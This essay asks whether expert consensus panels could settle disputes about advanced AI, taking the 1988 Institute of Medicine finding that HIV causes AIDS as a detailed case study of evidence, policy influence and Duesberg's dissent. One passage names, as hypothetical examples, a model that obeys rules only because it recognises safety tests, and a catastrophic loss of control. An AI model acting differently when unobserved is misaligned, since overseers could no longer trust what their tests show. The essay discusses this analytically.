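# Can expert consensus panels settle disputes about advanced AI? The 1988 finding that HIV causes AIDS as a test case

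## The 1988 committee and what it means to settle a dispute

On June 1, 1988, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine published *Confronting AIDS*, an update of a report that the Institute had issued 20 months earlier. The second chapter declared that "the evidence that HIV causes AIDS is scientifically conclusive." By then the federal government had counted about 62,200 AIDS cases in the United States, and there was no cure.

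The committee was a consensus panel, a group of experts whom a public or scientific body appoints to state jointly what the evidence on a question shows. Such panels are one way to handle a scientific question when many lives may depend on the answer and the public hears conflicting claims. They might also suit disputes over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some specialists fear that these systems will lead to catastrophe, others think the fear is baseless, and governments have to make policy in the meantime. The HIV finding is an appealing precedent because it concerned a deadly threat, rested on incomplete knowledge and turned out to be right. Its value as a precedent depends partly on what the committee set out to do.

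### HIV, AIDS and the antibody test

HIV, the human immunodeficiency virus, infects immune cells, including the T cells that help direct the body's defences, and depletes them over years. It is a retrovirus, which means it stores its genes as RNA and copies them into the DNA of the cells it enters. People with AIDS, acquired immune deficiency syndrome, have immune systems so weakened that they fall ill with infections and cancers that a healthy immune system would usually hold off. The 1988 committee described AIDS as the end stage of HIV infection.

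In 1982, the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) defined AIDS by those infections and cancers so that it could track cases. Researchers identified the virus later, in 1983 and 1984. Because doctors had already defined the syndrome by its symptoms, it might have turned out to have some other cause, so evidence could have refuted the claim that HIV causes AIDS.

Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes against a particular invader. An HIV antibody test looks for them in the blood, and doctors call a person who has them seropositive. The test can mislead because it detects the body's reaction to the virus rather than the virus itself. A person who caught HIV very recently may not yet have enough antibodies to detect. An uninfected newborn may test positive because of antibodies from the mother, as Hardy notes in *The Institute of Medicine Confronts AIDS Policy-Making*. False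 positives are a particular problem in groups where few people carry the virus. Still, the test let researchers identify infected people years before they fell ill, and from 1985 it let blood banks screen donations.

### The Institute and its first report

The Institute of Medicine was part of the National Academy of Sciences, a private society that Congress chartered in 1863 and required to advise the federal government on request. The Academy created the Institute in 1970 to examine health policy. The Institute could also take up questions on its own initiative, according to the front matter of its *Confronting AIDS* (1986).

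The Institute was slow to use that freedom on AIDS. When its governing Council raised the subject in 1983, the Institute's president, Fred Robbins, consulted the assistant secretary for health, who told him the Institute could do little, and Robbins agreed to wait for a government request. The Institute's own history, National Academies Press' *The Institute of Medicine and AIDS*, describes the Council growing restless. In November 1985, under a new president, Samuel Thier, the Council argued over how fast to move. Burton Weisbrod, an economist, wanted a survey of the field in perhaps three months, because information was changing too quickly for one of the Institute's usual two-year studies. Gilbert Omenn, the dean of a school of public health, thought the subject was too important and complex for such a quick survey.

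Thier and the Academy's president, Frank Press, settled on six months. The report came out on October 29, 1986. It called for spending $2 billion a year on education and research by the end of the decade, and all three television networks led their evening news with it.

In the terms of reference for the 1986 report, the Institute told the committee to assess current understanding of "the virus that causes" AIDS. So more than two years before the June 1988 finding, the Institute already treated the cause as known and asked its experts to start from there.

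### Eight members and a deadline

In the spring of 1987 Thier and Press agreed to form a smaller AIDS oversight committee. President Reagan announced an AIDS commission that June, and the Institute's Council was dismayed by its membership because few members knew much about the disease. That gave the Institute a reason to go ahead with its own committee, which first met in October 1987 with instructions to review and update the 1986 report and to advise the Academy on its AIDS projects.

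Theodore Cooper chaired the committee. He had trained in cardiovascular surgery, run the federal heart institute and served as assistant secretary for health. In the fall of 1987 he was vice chairman of the drug company Upjohn. By the time the report went to press, he was Upjohn's chairman and chief executive, according to National Academies Press' *Biographical Notes on Committee Members*.

Two of the other members, David Baltimore and Howard Temin, had shared the 1975 Nobel Prize with Renato Dulbecco. Baltimore and Temin had discovered reverse transcriptase, the enzyme retroviruses use to copy their RNA into DNA, so they were among the leading experts on HIV's family of viruses. Paul Volberding ran the AIDS program at San Francisco General Hospital. All three members had also worked on the 1986 report.

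The remaining members came from public health, economics and political science. Donald Hopkins had been deputy director of the CDC and had directed smallpox eradication in Sierra Leone. Kristine Gebbie headed Oregon's health division and also sat on Reagan's commission. Stuart Altman was an economist who specialised in health financing, and Kenneth Prewitt was a political scientist at the Rockefeller Foundation. This was a sensible group to write about drug treatment, schools and insurance, but anyone choosing a panel to settle a dispute about virology would have picked different people.

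A critic of the finding might cite Cooper's job as a compromising tie. But the 1986 committee, which did not include him, had started from the same premise about HIV.

Money for the update was short. Thier told the Council in November 1987 that the Institute was piecing together funds, mostly from the National Research Council, another arm of the Academy. Potential funders were inclined to wait for Reagan's commission to report. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, turned Thier down, saying it had already given to the Institute's endowment. The Institute spent $50,000 of its own money to publish and distribute the report.

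The committee wanted to publish the update in time to influence the two parties' platforms for the 1988 election, and it planned a short version for whoever won. That left it less than eight months from its first meeting to publication.

### Two pages out of 239

Nobody had asked the committee's eight members to hear the case for and against HIV and give a verdict. The passage on causation runs from page 33 to page 35 of a 239-page report. It opens a chapter that updates readers on the epidemic, and the Institute of Medicine's executive summary presents the cause of AIDS as a question "that has been resolved."

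According to the introduction, the question that kept coming up while the committee worked was whether AIDS warranted extraordinary measures, given the toll of heart disease and cancer. The Institute of Medicine panel answered that AIDS was a special case. The National Academies Press history reports disagreements within the committee that were also about policy. Altman proposed federal grants to pay for the care of people with HIV, and Gebbie wondered whether the country should fix its whole system of health financing instead. Volberding complained that the Reagan administration was too conservative to deal with the epidemic, and Cooper replied that this was why Congress had to have a share in any permanent AIDS commission.

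Most of the recommendations follow from these concerns. The committee asked for a rapid expansion of drug treatment, a federal law against discrimination, paid television advertising and more voluntary testing. The *New York Times* put the report on its front page the next day under the headline "Expert panel sees poor leadership in U.S. AIDS battle." Hardy cites the article.

There is no sign that any of the eight doubted that HIV causes AIDS. A well-known doubter, the Berkeley molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, had been disputing the claim in print since March 1987, but he had no seat on the committee, and Baltimore had already dismissed his argument in public. If the eight all accepted the claim before they met, their unanimity adds little to the case for it. To judge whether the finding was justified, a reader has to look at the studies behind it.

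### Two senses of "settle"

The committee's 1988 finding that HIV causes AIDS reported a scientific settlement and did little to bring it about. A scientific claim is settled when nearly all specialists accept it and build on it without arguing for it again. American AIDS research had largely reached that point before the committee first met. Blood banks had been screening for HIV antibodies for two years. In August 1987 the Institute had brought scientists, regulators, drug companies and activists together to discuss how to find and test drugs against the virus, and which patients should get experimental ones. Few people would organise work on that scale if they still doubted that the virus caused AIDS.

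A dispute is politically settled when governments and the public act as if a claim were true, whether or not every specialist agrees. A panel has more to contribute to this kind of settlement, because officials often need an outside body to support them. In August 1985, federal health officials stated that casual contact among schoolchildren appeared to carry no risk of spreading AIDS. That fall, a *New York Times*–CBS poll found that 47 percent of Americans thought a shared drinking glass could transmit it. The CDC's director had suggested over the summer that the Institute examine school admissions too. The CDC was seeking the Institute's authority more than any new data. According to the National Academies Press history, it "wanted company" in making such pronouncements.

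Support from others had only a limited effect on what the public believed. When the committee reported in 1988, a fifth of the public still believed that working near someone with AIDS put them at risk.

June Osborn, a public health dean who sat on the 1986 committee and later chaired the National Commission on AIDS, thought the Institute's backing had mattered a good deal. In *The Institute of Medicine's Response to the AIDS Epidemic*, she argues that politicians would have found it hard to start a public discussion of sexuality and drug use without that backing. Gebbie was more guarded, writing in an accompanying essay that the Institute's role as an arbiter of scientific knowledge kept people from seeing it as broad-based enough to deal with the social and economic issues around HIV.

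An episode from 1987 supports her point. Congress barred the CDC from funding educational programs so frank that some might regard them as promoting homosexual activity. The committee objected that explicit advice helped gay men avoid a fatal illness. Even if every member of Congress had accepted that HIV causes AIDS, some could still have voted for the restriction, because the dispute was over what the government should be willing to say about sex.

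### Three types of claim about AI

The argument over advanced AI includes claims that require different kinds of evidence, so a panel might do well on one and badly on another.

Some of the claims concern what AI systems can do now, such as the claim that a particular model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a working attack on it without human help. People who disagree about this can test it by giving the model the software. A success is hard to dispute, though a failure may only mean that the testers set the task up badly.

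Other claims concern how systems behave and why. Suppose someone says that a model obeys its rules during safety tests because it has recognised the tests, and that it would break the rules if it thought nobody was checking. This is a claim about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. Experimenters can record what the model does, but they have to infer why, and other explanations may fit the same behaviour. Of the three types of claim, this is the closest in form to "HIV causes AIDS," where doctors could see the illness but had to work out its cause.

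The last type concerns what future systems will cause. The best-known example is the claim that if companies build AI systems able to outperform people at nearly everything, there will be a catastrophic loss of control. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Nobody can test those future systems because they do not exist yet.

AIDS researchers also had to forecast the epidemic, and they were much less sure of their forecasts than of the cause. In October 1987, the month the oversight committee first met, the Institute of Medicine held a workshop on modelling the epidemic. The participants concluded that no model or data they had or could foresee would allow reliable and specific long-range predictions. The committee agreed. The Institute's executive summary, which calls the evidence on HIV conclusive, also describes the existing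 data as "sorely insufficient for definitive projections" of the epidemic's course. Those forecasters knew the cause of the disease and had tens of thousands of cases to work from, while anyone forecasting an AI catastrophe has no earlier cases.

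## The evidence the committee relied on

The Institute of Medicine committee did no research of its own on the cause of AIDS. Its two pages on the subject cite eight sources, including a conference paper and a news article. The committee held that a "confluence of evidence" shows that an organism causes a disease. A confluence is several independent lines of evidence that point to the same cause and would be hard to explain together in any other way. The lines of evidence for HIV differ a lot in strength, but the committee did not rank them, except to say that blood transfusions gave perhaps the clearest evidence.

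### Frozen blood, neighbourhoods and the virus itself

Epidemiologists noticed early that AIDS was spreading in much the same pattern as hepatitis B, a virus transmitted through blood and sex. They also had frozen blood samples from hepatitis B studies that had enrolled about 6,875 gay and bisexual men from the San Francisco City Clinic between 1978 and 1980. When AIDS appeared in 1981, six of the first ten men reported with it in the city had taken part in these studies.

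The CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome in the San Francisco Cohort Study, 1978-1985* reported that 4.5 percent of a representative sample of the men in the cohort had HIV antibodies in 1978, and 67.3 percent had them in 1984. An earlier count of clinic samples from the city, which the CDC published in 1984, found antibodies in 1 of 100 samples from 1978, 12 of 48 from 1980 and 140 of 215 from 1984.

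The committee reasoned that if HIV causes AIDS, the virus must be new to the population and must become common before the illness does. San Francisco fitted this pattern. It might not have, for instance if antibodies had turned up only in men who were already ill. But the fit proves little, because a harmless virus that reached the city in the late 1970s and spread through sex would have produced the same pattern of antibodies in the frozen blood samples.

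The association also held for smaller groups. Rates of HIV among gay men in San Francisco and New York, and among people who injected drugs in New York, matched later AIDS cases in the same groups. In San Francisco, the two also matched by neighbourhood. The committee added that AIDS was unknown in populations without HIV antibodies. This sort of evidence is limited because a neighbourhood with a lot of HIV probably also has more of the other sexually transmitted infections.

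The committee then reported that, as laboratory methods improved, researchers could find HIV in close to 100 percent of people with AIDS and did not find it in people who were not at risk. Its source for the first claim was Booth's *A Rebel Without a Cause of AIDS* (1988), a news article in *Science* about Duesberg. A laboratory study would have been a better citation for a point this important.

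Even if every AIDS patient had HIV, the virus might have been a result of the disease, another infection that takes hold when the immune system fails. To rule that out, researchers had to find people who had HIV but were still well, and see whether they later developed AIDS.

### What happened to 809 men

The San Francisco Men's Health Study began in June 1984. *Sexual practices and risk of infection by the human immunodeficiency virus* (Winkelstein, Lyman and colleagues, 1987) describes its cohort of 1,034 single men aged 25 to 54. The researchers recruited them by random sampling, so the cohort was not limited to men who had gone to a clinic. Of the gay and bisexual men, 48.5 percent already had HIV when they joined, and none of the heterosexual men did.

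In April 1988 Winkelstein presented results to a scientific forum on the cause of AIDS, and the committee used them in its report. None of the heterosexual men had caught HIV or developed AIDS. The results for the other men are below, and for those who joined without HIV, they cover the first 30 months of follow-up.

| Gay and bisexual men | Number | AIDS cases | Share with AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
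| Stayed free of HIV | 374 | 0 | 0% |
| Caught HIV during the study | 36 | 3 | 8% |
| Had HIV when they joined | 399 | 52 | 13% |

The committee put the probability of such a result arising by chance at less than one in a million. That was a considerable understatement. Suppose HIV had nothing to do with AIDS, so that each of the 55 cases was equally likely to turn up in any of the 809 men, of whom 435 had HIV. The first case would have a 435/809 chance of falling on a man with HIV, or about 54 percent. The second would have a slightly smaller chance, 434/808, because one of those men is already taken, and the chance would keep shrinking. The probability that all 55 cases fall among the men with HIV is therefore below

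(435/809)⁵⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵,

or about 1.5 in a million billion. A sceptic might object that the 36 men who caught HIV during the study spent part of it without the virus. Leaving them out makes no real difference: the bound becomes (399/773)⁵², or about 1.2 in a million billion.

This is the probability of a result this lopsided if every man had the same risk of AIDS, whether or not he had HIV. It is not the probability that HIV is harmless, because the men with HIV might have had a higher risk for some other reason.

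Such a reason would be a confounder, a third factor that produces both the suspected cause and the effect, making them look causally linked. The number of sexual partners was an obvious place to look for one. Winkelstein and colleagues found HIV in 17.6 percent of the gay and bisexual men who reported no male partners in the previous two years, and in 70.8 percent of those who reported more than 50. Men with that many partners probably caught more infections of other kinds, and they may have taken more drugs. If one of those things destroyed the immune system and HIV was merely more common in the same men, AIDS would still have clustered among the men with HIV. A larger study would have shown the same clustering, and chance would have been even less likely to produce it.

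The results limit what the confounder could be. About 29 percent of the men with more than 50 partners joined the study without HIV, so many men had lived the way this theory blames without catching HIV. If the 374 men who stayed free of HIV had run just a quarter of the AIDS risk of the others, we would expect about 12 of them to have developed AIDS, and the chance of seeing no cases would be roughly 6 in a million. The confounder would therefore have to be nearly absent from men without HIV. It is hard to think of a drug or habit that fits, though a second germ spread along with HIV might.

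Another San Francisco study counts against the lifestyle explanation more directly, although the committee cited it only for how fast men with HIV fell ill. Moss, Bacchetti and colleagues (1988), in *Seropositivity for HIV and the development of AIDS or AIDS related condition*, recruited gay men at random from neighbourhoods, from clinics for sexually transmitted diseases, and from among the sexual partners of AIDS patients. In these three groups, 39, 71 and 74 percent of the men had HIV. Among those with HIV, nearly the same proportion of each group developed AIDS during the study, at 16, 16 and 19 percent. Neither sexual activity nor past venereal disease predicted which of them would fall ill. How the men lived seems to have affected whether they caught HIV, but made little difference to whether they then developed AIDS. The study had only 50 AIDS cases, however, so it could have missed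 a modest effect.

### Transfusions and births

To exclude a confounder properly, an experimenter would infect a random half of a group of similar people, which nobody could do with a fatal virus. Hospitals had come close to this by accident when they gave contaminated blood to patients without regard to how those patients lived. An accident or policy that exposes some people but not others to a suspected cause, much as an experimenter would, is called a natural experiment. By 1988 the United States had reported more than 1,500 AIDS cases associated with transfusions.

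The committee drew on *Transmission of human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) by blood transfusions screened as negative* (Ward, Holmberg and colleagues, 1988) to describe in detail 13 people with HIV who had received blood from seven donors who tested negative at the time. Later tests showed that all seven donors had HIV, which they had apparently caught too recently for the first test to detect. When the investigators examined the recipients 8 to 20 months after the transfusions, one had AIDS and three had other illnesses related to HIV.

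The committee wrote that none of the 13 had any other risk factor, but Ward and colleagues had said this of only 12. The error does not damage the argument. For at least 12 of these people, the investigators could find no sexual or drug history that would explain the infection, so there is no basis for attributing any AIDS among them to such a history.

One of the recipients who fell ill was a baby girl given transfusions shortly after birth. Her fraternal twin received none and stayed healthy. Anything harmful in their mother's health or habits during the pregnancy would have put both at risk. A single pair is weak evidence. Fraternal twins differ genetically, and a newborn who needs transfusions may already be the weaker of the two, though weakness at birth would not explain how the girl got HIV.

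Apart from the twin, this study has no comparison group, because Ward and colleagues wanted to know how safe screened blood was and so started with recipients who already had HIV. A better comparison appears later in the same chapter of the Institute of Medicine report, though the committee did not use it to argue about cause. Children who develop AIDS from a transfusion tend to do so within a year, so if HIV was responsible, the start of blood screening in 1985 should have quickly reduced new cases among them. Over the two years before the report, these children were the only group in which new AIDS cases declined steadily.

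Blood banks were also trying to turn away high-risk donors, which would have kept out other germs as well. A second germ therefore remained possible in principle, but it would have had to spread with HIV through sex, shared needles, transfusions and birth without infecting people who did not have HIV.

The committee's last line of evidence came from babies born to infected mothers. The committee put the risk that a mother would pass HIV to her baby at 30 to 50 percent, and noted that doctors later diagnosed AIDS in the infected infants. This was a less clean natural experiment than the transfusions. Babies have no sexual history and inject no drugs, but more than 80 percent of HIV infection in children had a direct link to a parent who injected drugs, and a mother's drug use can harm a baby before birth. At least half the babies of infected mothers did not contract HIV, so researchers could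 have compared them with the infected babies, but the committee gave no AIDS rates for either group.

### Knowing the cause before the mechanism

The committee acknowledged that scientists did not fully understand how HIV destroys the immune system. They knew that the virus attaches to certain immune cells when a protein on its surface binds to a molecule called CD4 on theirs. The committee listed several proposals for what happens next. Infected T cells might fuse with healthy ones into clumps that then die, the virus might infect stem cells, or substances made by the virus might stop immune cells from working. The committee argued that a complete understanding of how a disease develops "is not a prerequisite to knowing its etiology," meaning its cause.

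Researchers can establish a cause before anyone knows how it works inside the cell, by comparing people who were exposed to it with similar people who were not. Blood banks, for example, nearly eliminated transmission by transfusion by screening out infected blood, without knowing how the virus depletes T cells. A known mechanism would still have helped the committee. It would have given a reason to expect the disease that did not depend on comparing groups of people, and so a further check against a hidden confounder.

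Animal experiments had not shown that HIV causes AIDS. Chimpanzees could catch HIV but had not developed immune deficiency from it. Macaques developed an AIDS-like disease, and many died, but the cause was SIV, a related monkey virus. The Institute of Medicine committee considered the macaque disease the best parallel available. Accidental needle injuries were the closest thing to deliberately infecting healthy adults. In the three American studies the committee listed, 4 of 777 health workers caught HIV this way, too few to show whether infection led to AIDS.

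The case for HIV was partly indirect. Indirect evidence supports a claim by inference, for example from a correlation, a laboratory model or a trend, without anyone observing the claimed event. Nobody had run an experiment that gave HIV to one group of people and withheld it from another. But researchers had seen AIDS follow infection in gay men, transfusion patients and infants, who had little in common apart from the virus. This pattern justified the word "conclusive" much more than the tiny probability from San Francisco did.

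### What the same report left open

The committee was much less sure about other questions, including how many infected people would fall ill. In 1986 the Institute of Medicine had described the proportion as "not yet known." In 1985 the CDC had found it encouraging that about two-thirds of a small group of men infected for around five years had no AIDS or related illness. By 1988 more than 40 percent of the infected men in the longest-running San Francisco cohort had AIDS after eight and a half years. The committee now expected the great majority of infected people to develop AIDS without an effective treatment. It also mentioned a statistical model in which all of them might develop it within 13 years.

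Later studies supported the committee's own judgement more than they supported the model. In *Course of HIV-I infection in a cohort of homosexual and bisexual men* (1990), Rutherford, Lifson and colleagues estimated that 51 percent of the San Francisco clinic's infected men would have AIDS within 10 years. *Long-term HIV-1 infection without immunologic progression* (1994), a study of 588 men from a municipal clinic, put the figure at 69 percent after 14 years. A few infected people go a very long time without the disease progressing. *Under the Radar*, a 2025 review, describes "elite controllers," whose virus remains undetectable without treatment for more than 10 or 20 years.

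The course of the epidemic was harder to predict because it depended on what people would do. The US Public Health Service had projected 270,000 American AIDS cases and 179,000 deaths by the end of 1991. Reported cases had followed the projection closely so far, but the method assumed that existing trends would continue. The Institute of Medicine committee noted that models giving similar estimates for the present could give very different ones for the future. Modellers were also still using figures from the 1940s to estimate the number of gay men.

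The committee said only that the number of cases would probably keep growing into the next century. This vaguer forecast was good. In 1988 the World Health Organization estimated that 5 to 10 million people had HIV. The US government's institute for infectious diseases (NIAID, 1995) reported that 19.5 million people had caught it between the start of the epidemic and late 1994, and that the World Health Organization expected 30 to 40 million by 2000.

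The committee had conflicting evidence about heterosexual spread. Heterosexual contact accounted for 4 percent of American cases, and the rapid increases that some had predicted had not happened. But cases from heterosexual contact were growing faster than any others, and in parts of Africa heterosexual sex was enough to sustain the epidemic. The committee called the extent of future spread uncertain and warned against complacency. The United States did not later have a heterosexual epidemic on the African scale.

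The committee was most pessimistic about a vaccine, and judged the country no closer to a licensed one than it had been two years earlier. Experimental vaccines had led chimpanzees to make antibodies that blocked HIV in laboratory cultures, but the animals still became infected when researchers exposed them to the virus. Later events justified the committee's pessimism. In 1997 President Clinton pledged support for developing a vaccine within ten years, a timetable that the head of the American effort thought optimistic, according to *Stalled vaccine effort gets new boost in U.S* (1997). A vaccine trial that enrolled 4,684 men at high risk of infection ran from 1998 to 2002. *High and Persistent HIV Seroincidence in Men Who Have Sex with Men* (Ackers, Greenberg and colleagues, 2012) reports that the vaccine had no overall protective effect.

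## What the finding changed, and how the scientific dissent was answered

Hardy, who was on the Institute of Medicine's staff until 1995, lists several federal actions that the Institute's two AIDS reports are credited with stimulating. Federal spending on AIDS nearly doubled from fiscal 1987 to fiscal 1988, and Congress appropriated nearly $1.5 billion for fiscal 1989, 40 percent more than the year before. In August 1989 the government chartered a National Commission on AIDS, which both reports had requested. A year later Congress passed the Ryan White Act, which gave cities and states federal grants for the care of people with HIV, much as the 1988 committee had proposed. The National Academies Press history adds that the 1986 report helped persuade the United States to pay its dues for the World Health Organization's AIDS programs.

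Both accounts come from the Institute's side, and neither separates the influence of the reports from the other pressures on Congress to act.

### The dates and the rival causes

The 1988 report cannot explain the near-doubling of federal AIDS spending from fiscal 1987 to fiscal 1988. Fiscal 1988 began in October 1987, the month the oversight committee first met, and was two-thirds over when the committee published. Hardy's figures imply that the government spent about $1.07 billion in fiscal 1988 and a little over half of that in fiscal 1987, so more than half of the increase between fiscal 1987 and fiscal 1989 came too early for the 1988 finding to have caused it.

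The 1986 report is a better candidate because it came out a year before fiscal 1988 began and specified a sum. The *New York Times* later wrote that many members of Congress had used it as a benchmark for the national effort. But Congress was already ahead of the White House. According to the National Academies Press history, the *Washington Post*'s story on the report gave Congress much of the credit for what federal leadership there was.

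By June 1988 the Institute was one of many sources of advice on AIDS. President Reagan's AIDS commission delivered its final report on June 27, with recommendations so similar to the Institute's that *Science* wrote about the agreement between the two groups instead of covering the Institute's report on its own. The surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, had become widely admired for promoting safe sex. The *Times* called the Institute's update the "opening salvo" in a busy week of AIDS reports. Any of these, or simply the growing number of patients, could have led to the $1.5 billion for 1989.

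The committee's influence is easier to see in the design of the National Commission. Cooper had wanted Congress to have a share in it, and the AIDS Amendments of 1988 let Congress choose ten of the voting members and the president two. The committee's clearest effect, though also its smallest, was a roundtable that the Institute set up in December 1988 after the committee endorsed the idea. Drug companies, regulators, researchers and patients' advocates could meet there to discuss how to speed up AIDS drugs and vaccines.

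Even if the committee deserved credit for all of these measures, it would not follow that its sentence about causation had mattered, and it is hard to find any funding that depended on its calling the evidence "conclusive." Grants for hospital care did not depend on it, since patients with pneumonia need a bed whatever has destroyed their immune systems. Research on antiviral drugs did depend on HIV being the cause, but the officials who paid for that research already believed it was. Frank Lilly, a geneticist on Reagan's Presidential Commission on the HIV Epidemic, opened its *Hearing on Research* (1988) in February by saying that "the vast majority of scientists and physicians" agreed that HIV was the fundamental cause. Peter Duesberg was on the witness list two days later, for a session on factors that might act alongside HIV. The commission later made recommendations much like the Institute's.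 The near-doubling of the budget had followed a report that took the cause for granted.

### Duesberg's objections

The finding might still have mattered to scientists if it had ended the argument with Duesberg. He was a serious opponent who had spent much of his career on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. Hehlmann (2026) recounts in *Prof. Peter Duesberg* that Duesberg and Peter Vogt discovered cancer-causing genes in viruses in 1970. The National Academy of Sciences elected Duesberg in 1986, and he held a National Institutes of Health award for outstanding investigators from 1985 to 1992.

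Duesberg made his case most compactly in *HIV is Not the Cause of AIDS* (1988). *Science* printed it on July 29, eight weeks after the committee's report, with an opposing article by Blattner, Gallo and Temin (1988). Each side also replied to the other. William Blattner was an AIDS epidemiologist, Robert Gallo was a co-discoverer of HIV, and Howard Temin had just served on the Institute's committee.

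Duesberg accepted that people with AIDS tended to have antibodies to HIV, but he thought a confounder could explain it. He argued that antibodies are normally a sign that the body has beaten a virus, so he saw a positive test as evidence of a successful natural vaccination. He wanted to see HIV active in patients while they were ill before he would blame it. He also argued that researchers had used the same kind of evidence to wrongly blame viruses for other diseases. One was kuru, a fatal brain disease for which they had proposed a "slow virus" that nobody could find. Later research supported him on this example, tracing kuru to a misfolded protein.

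Duesberg's formal standard was a set of rules associated with Robert Koch, the nineteenth-century bacteriologist. They require researchers to find the microbe in every case of the disease, isolate it, and show that it causes the disease in a healthy host. Duesberg wrote that laboratories had failed to isolate HIV from 20 to 50 percent of AIDS patients, and that the virus had not produced AIDS in chimpanzees or in healthy people infected by accident.

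In the reply that *Science* printed with Duesberg's article, Blattner, Gallo and Temin said that better methods now detected HIV in essentially all patients, and that two of the papers Duesberg cited reported isolating it from all of theirs. They noted that Koch's postulates were older than the discovery of viruses, and that many viruses infect several species but sicken only some of them. They also cited accidental needle injuries that had led to infection and then to AIDS. These were good answers, although there were still few needle-injury cases.

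Duesberg's best argument was about numbers of cells. AIDS patients lose their T cells, yet studies of patients found HIV active in at most about 1 in 10,000 of these cells. The virus takes about two days to reproduce, and in two days the body replaces about 5 percent of its T cells. Suppose every infected cell died in that time. The body would still be replacing T cells

5% ÷ 0.01% = 500

times as fast as the virus was killing them.

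Blattner, Gallo and Temin conceded that HIV infected only a small fraction of T cells and that nobody knew exactly how the cells disappeared. As a partial answer, they noted that about 15 percent of monocytes and macrophages, which are other immune cells, contained a viral protein in AIDS patients. They added that laboratory studies had suggested several ways HIV might deplete T cells without infecting each one.

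They also answered Duesberg with his own work. He was famous for research on *src*, a gene that causes tumours in chickens, though nobody could yet explain how it turned a cell cancerous. They argued that if he could be sure of the cause without knowing the mechanism, they could be sure that HIV causes AIDS. The comparison is clever but slightly overstates the evidence for HIV, because researchers could put *src* into chicken cells and watch what happened, and they had no such experiment for HIV in people.

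Duesberg also argued that the long delay between HIV infection and AIDS made no sense. HIV provokes antibodies within a month or two, but AIDS followed about eight years later on average. His opponents answered that such a delay was possible, because other viruses, including hepatitis B and the virus that causes shingles, also do harm long after antibodies appear.

### An argument over transfusions

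Blattner, Gallo and Temin proposed a more practical standard than Koch's postulates. They wrote that scientists conclude a virus causes a disease if the two consistently occur together and blocking the virus prevents the disease. They argued that blood screening met the second condition because AIDS from transfusions had declined among newborns.

In his response to Blattner and colleagues, Duesberg cited government counts that seemed to contradict them. In the year to May 1988, AIDS cases linked to transfusions had doubled among adults, to 752, and tripled among children, to 68, even though screening had reduced infected transfusions fortyfold three years earlier.

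The adult figure is weak evidence for him. If AIDS takes about eight years to develop, most of the adults who fell ill in 1988 would have had their transfusions before screening began. The figure for children is harder to reconcile with the decline that his opponents and the committee reported. The CDC's broader 1987 definition of AIDS may be part of the explanation, since it would have raised the count even if no more children were falling ill.

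A few more years of data resolved the matter. By the end of 1994 the CDC had counted 7,223 AIDS cases from transfusions and transplanted tissue, and virtually all of them could be traced to transfusions before screening began in 1985, according to NIAID. If the blood itself or the patients' poor health had caused AIDS, people who had transfusions after 1985 should have developed it too.

### The April forum and Temin's two roles

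Specialists had already debated the cause of AIDS at the April 1988 forum where Winkelstein presented the San Francisco figures that the committee used. Harold Ginsberg, a microbiologist at Columbia University, published a summary of the forum in an AIDS journal, and NIAID lists it among the scientific replies to people who deny that HIV causes AIDS.

Temin put his name to both the committee's finding in June and the *Science* rebuttal in July, so the two are not independent endorsements. Temin and Ginsberg also told *The Scientist*, a magazine for researchers, that a later article by Duesberg "still contained errors." Duesberg objected to this remark in *Duesburg Appeals*. A fairly small group of people wrote or spoke much of the public response to him. Duesberg could reasonably have said that the committee had no neutral judge of his case.

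But Temin's double role does not weaken the evidence itself. Other people had run the San Francisco study and traced the infected blood donors, and they had published or presented their data for anyone to examine. Gallo arguably had more at stake than Temin, since his reputation rested partly on HIV being the cause.

Neither the rebuttal nor the reply in the *Science* exchange cites the committee's report, although one of the three signatories had helped to write it. The signatories may have finished their text before the report came out. They relied on studies of blood recipients, infants and gay men rather than on the panel's authority. Two years later in *Nature*, *Duesberg, HIV and AIDS* (Weiss and Jaffe, 1990) took the same approach, and its 27 references do not include the report. It compared the dissent to the old belief that bad air causes epidemics.

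### The dissent continues

The panel did not persuade Duesberg. On June 14, 1988, two weeks after the report, he submitted a long paper against HIV to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the journal of the Institute's parent body. The paper, Duesberg (1989), appeared the following February after revisions. It had 196 references, according to Liversidege's *PNAS Publication Of AIDS Article Spurs Debate Over Peer Review*. He published in the same journal again in 1991. In *Infectious AIDS*, Duesberg (1994) objected that the committees that had declared HIV the cause relied on circumstantial evidence.

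Duesberg also reached well beyond virologists. In 1990 he and a graduate student, Bryan Ellison, wrote an article for *Policy Review*, a conservative magazine. It drew more letters than any other article in the magazine's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Duesberg's Ideas--and the Rebuttals*. One letter came from Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist who studied AIDS and wrote that HIV was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. Kary Mullis, who won the 1993 Nobel Prize in chemistry, wrote the foreword to Duesberg's 1996 book. In December 1994 *Science* published an eight-page special report on Duesberg's views, as Goodman noted in *A Controversy That Will Not Die*.

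Duesberg did suffer professionally for his dissent. Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, reported in The New York Review of Books in 1996 that the National Institutes of Health had declined to renew Duesberg's cancer grant and that the editor of *Nature* had refused to let him reply to a 1993 paper on drug use. The National Institute on Drug Abuse twice turned down his proposal to test on animals whether nitrite inhalants, a recreational drug popular with gay men, could cause AIDS. The editor of *Science* had written in support of the experiment.

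Horton thought Duesberg was wrong about HIV but should have received the funding anyway. He was probably right. The experiment would have cost very little compared with a federal AIDS research budget of $1.4 billion, and the agency gave Duesberg a legitimate grievance by refusing to fund it.

### Testing the drug explanation

By the early 1990s Duesberg was arguing that long-term drug use caused AIDS in America and Europe. He blamed nitrites, cocaine and amphetamines, and also AZT, the first drug licensed against HIV, which he called "AIDS by prescription." He considered HIV a harmless virus that happened to be common among people who took drugs.

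Horton noticed that Duesberg had refused to accept correlations as evidence that HIV causes AIDS, but relied on correlations to argue that drugs did. Still, researchers could check his theory. If drugs were the cause, men who took them but did not have HIV should have been getting AIDS.

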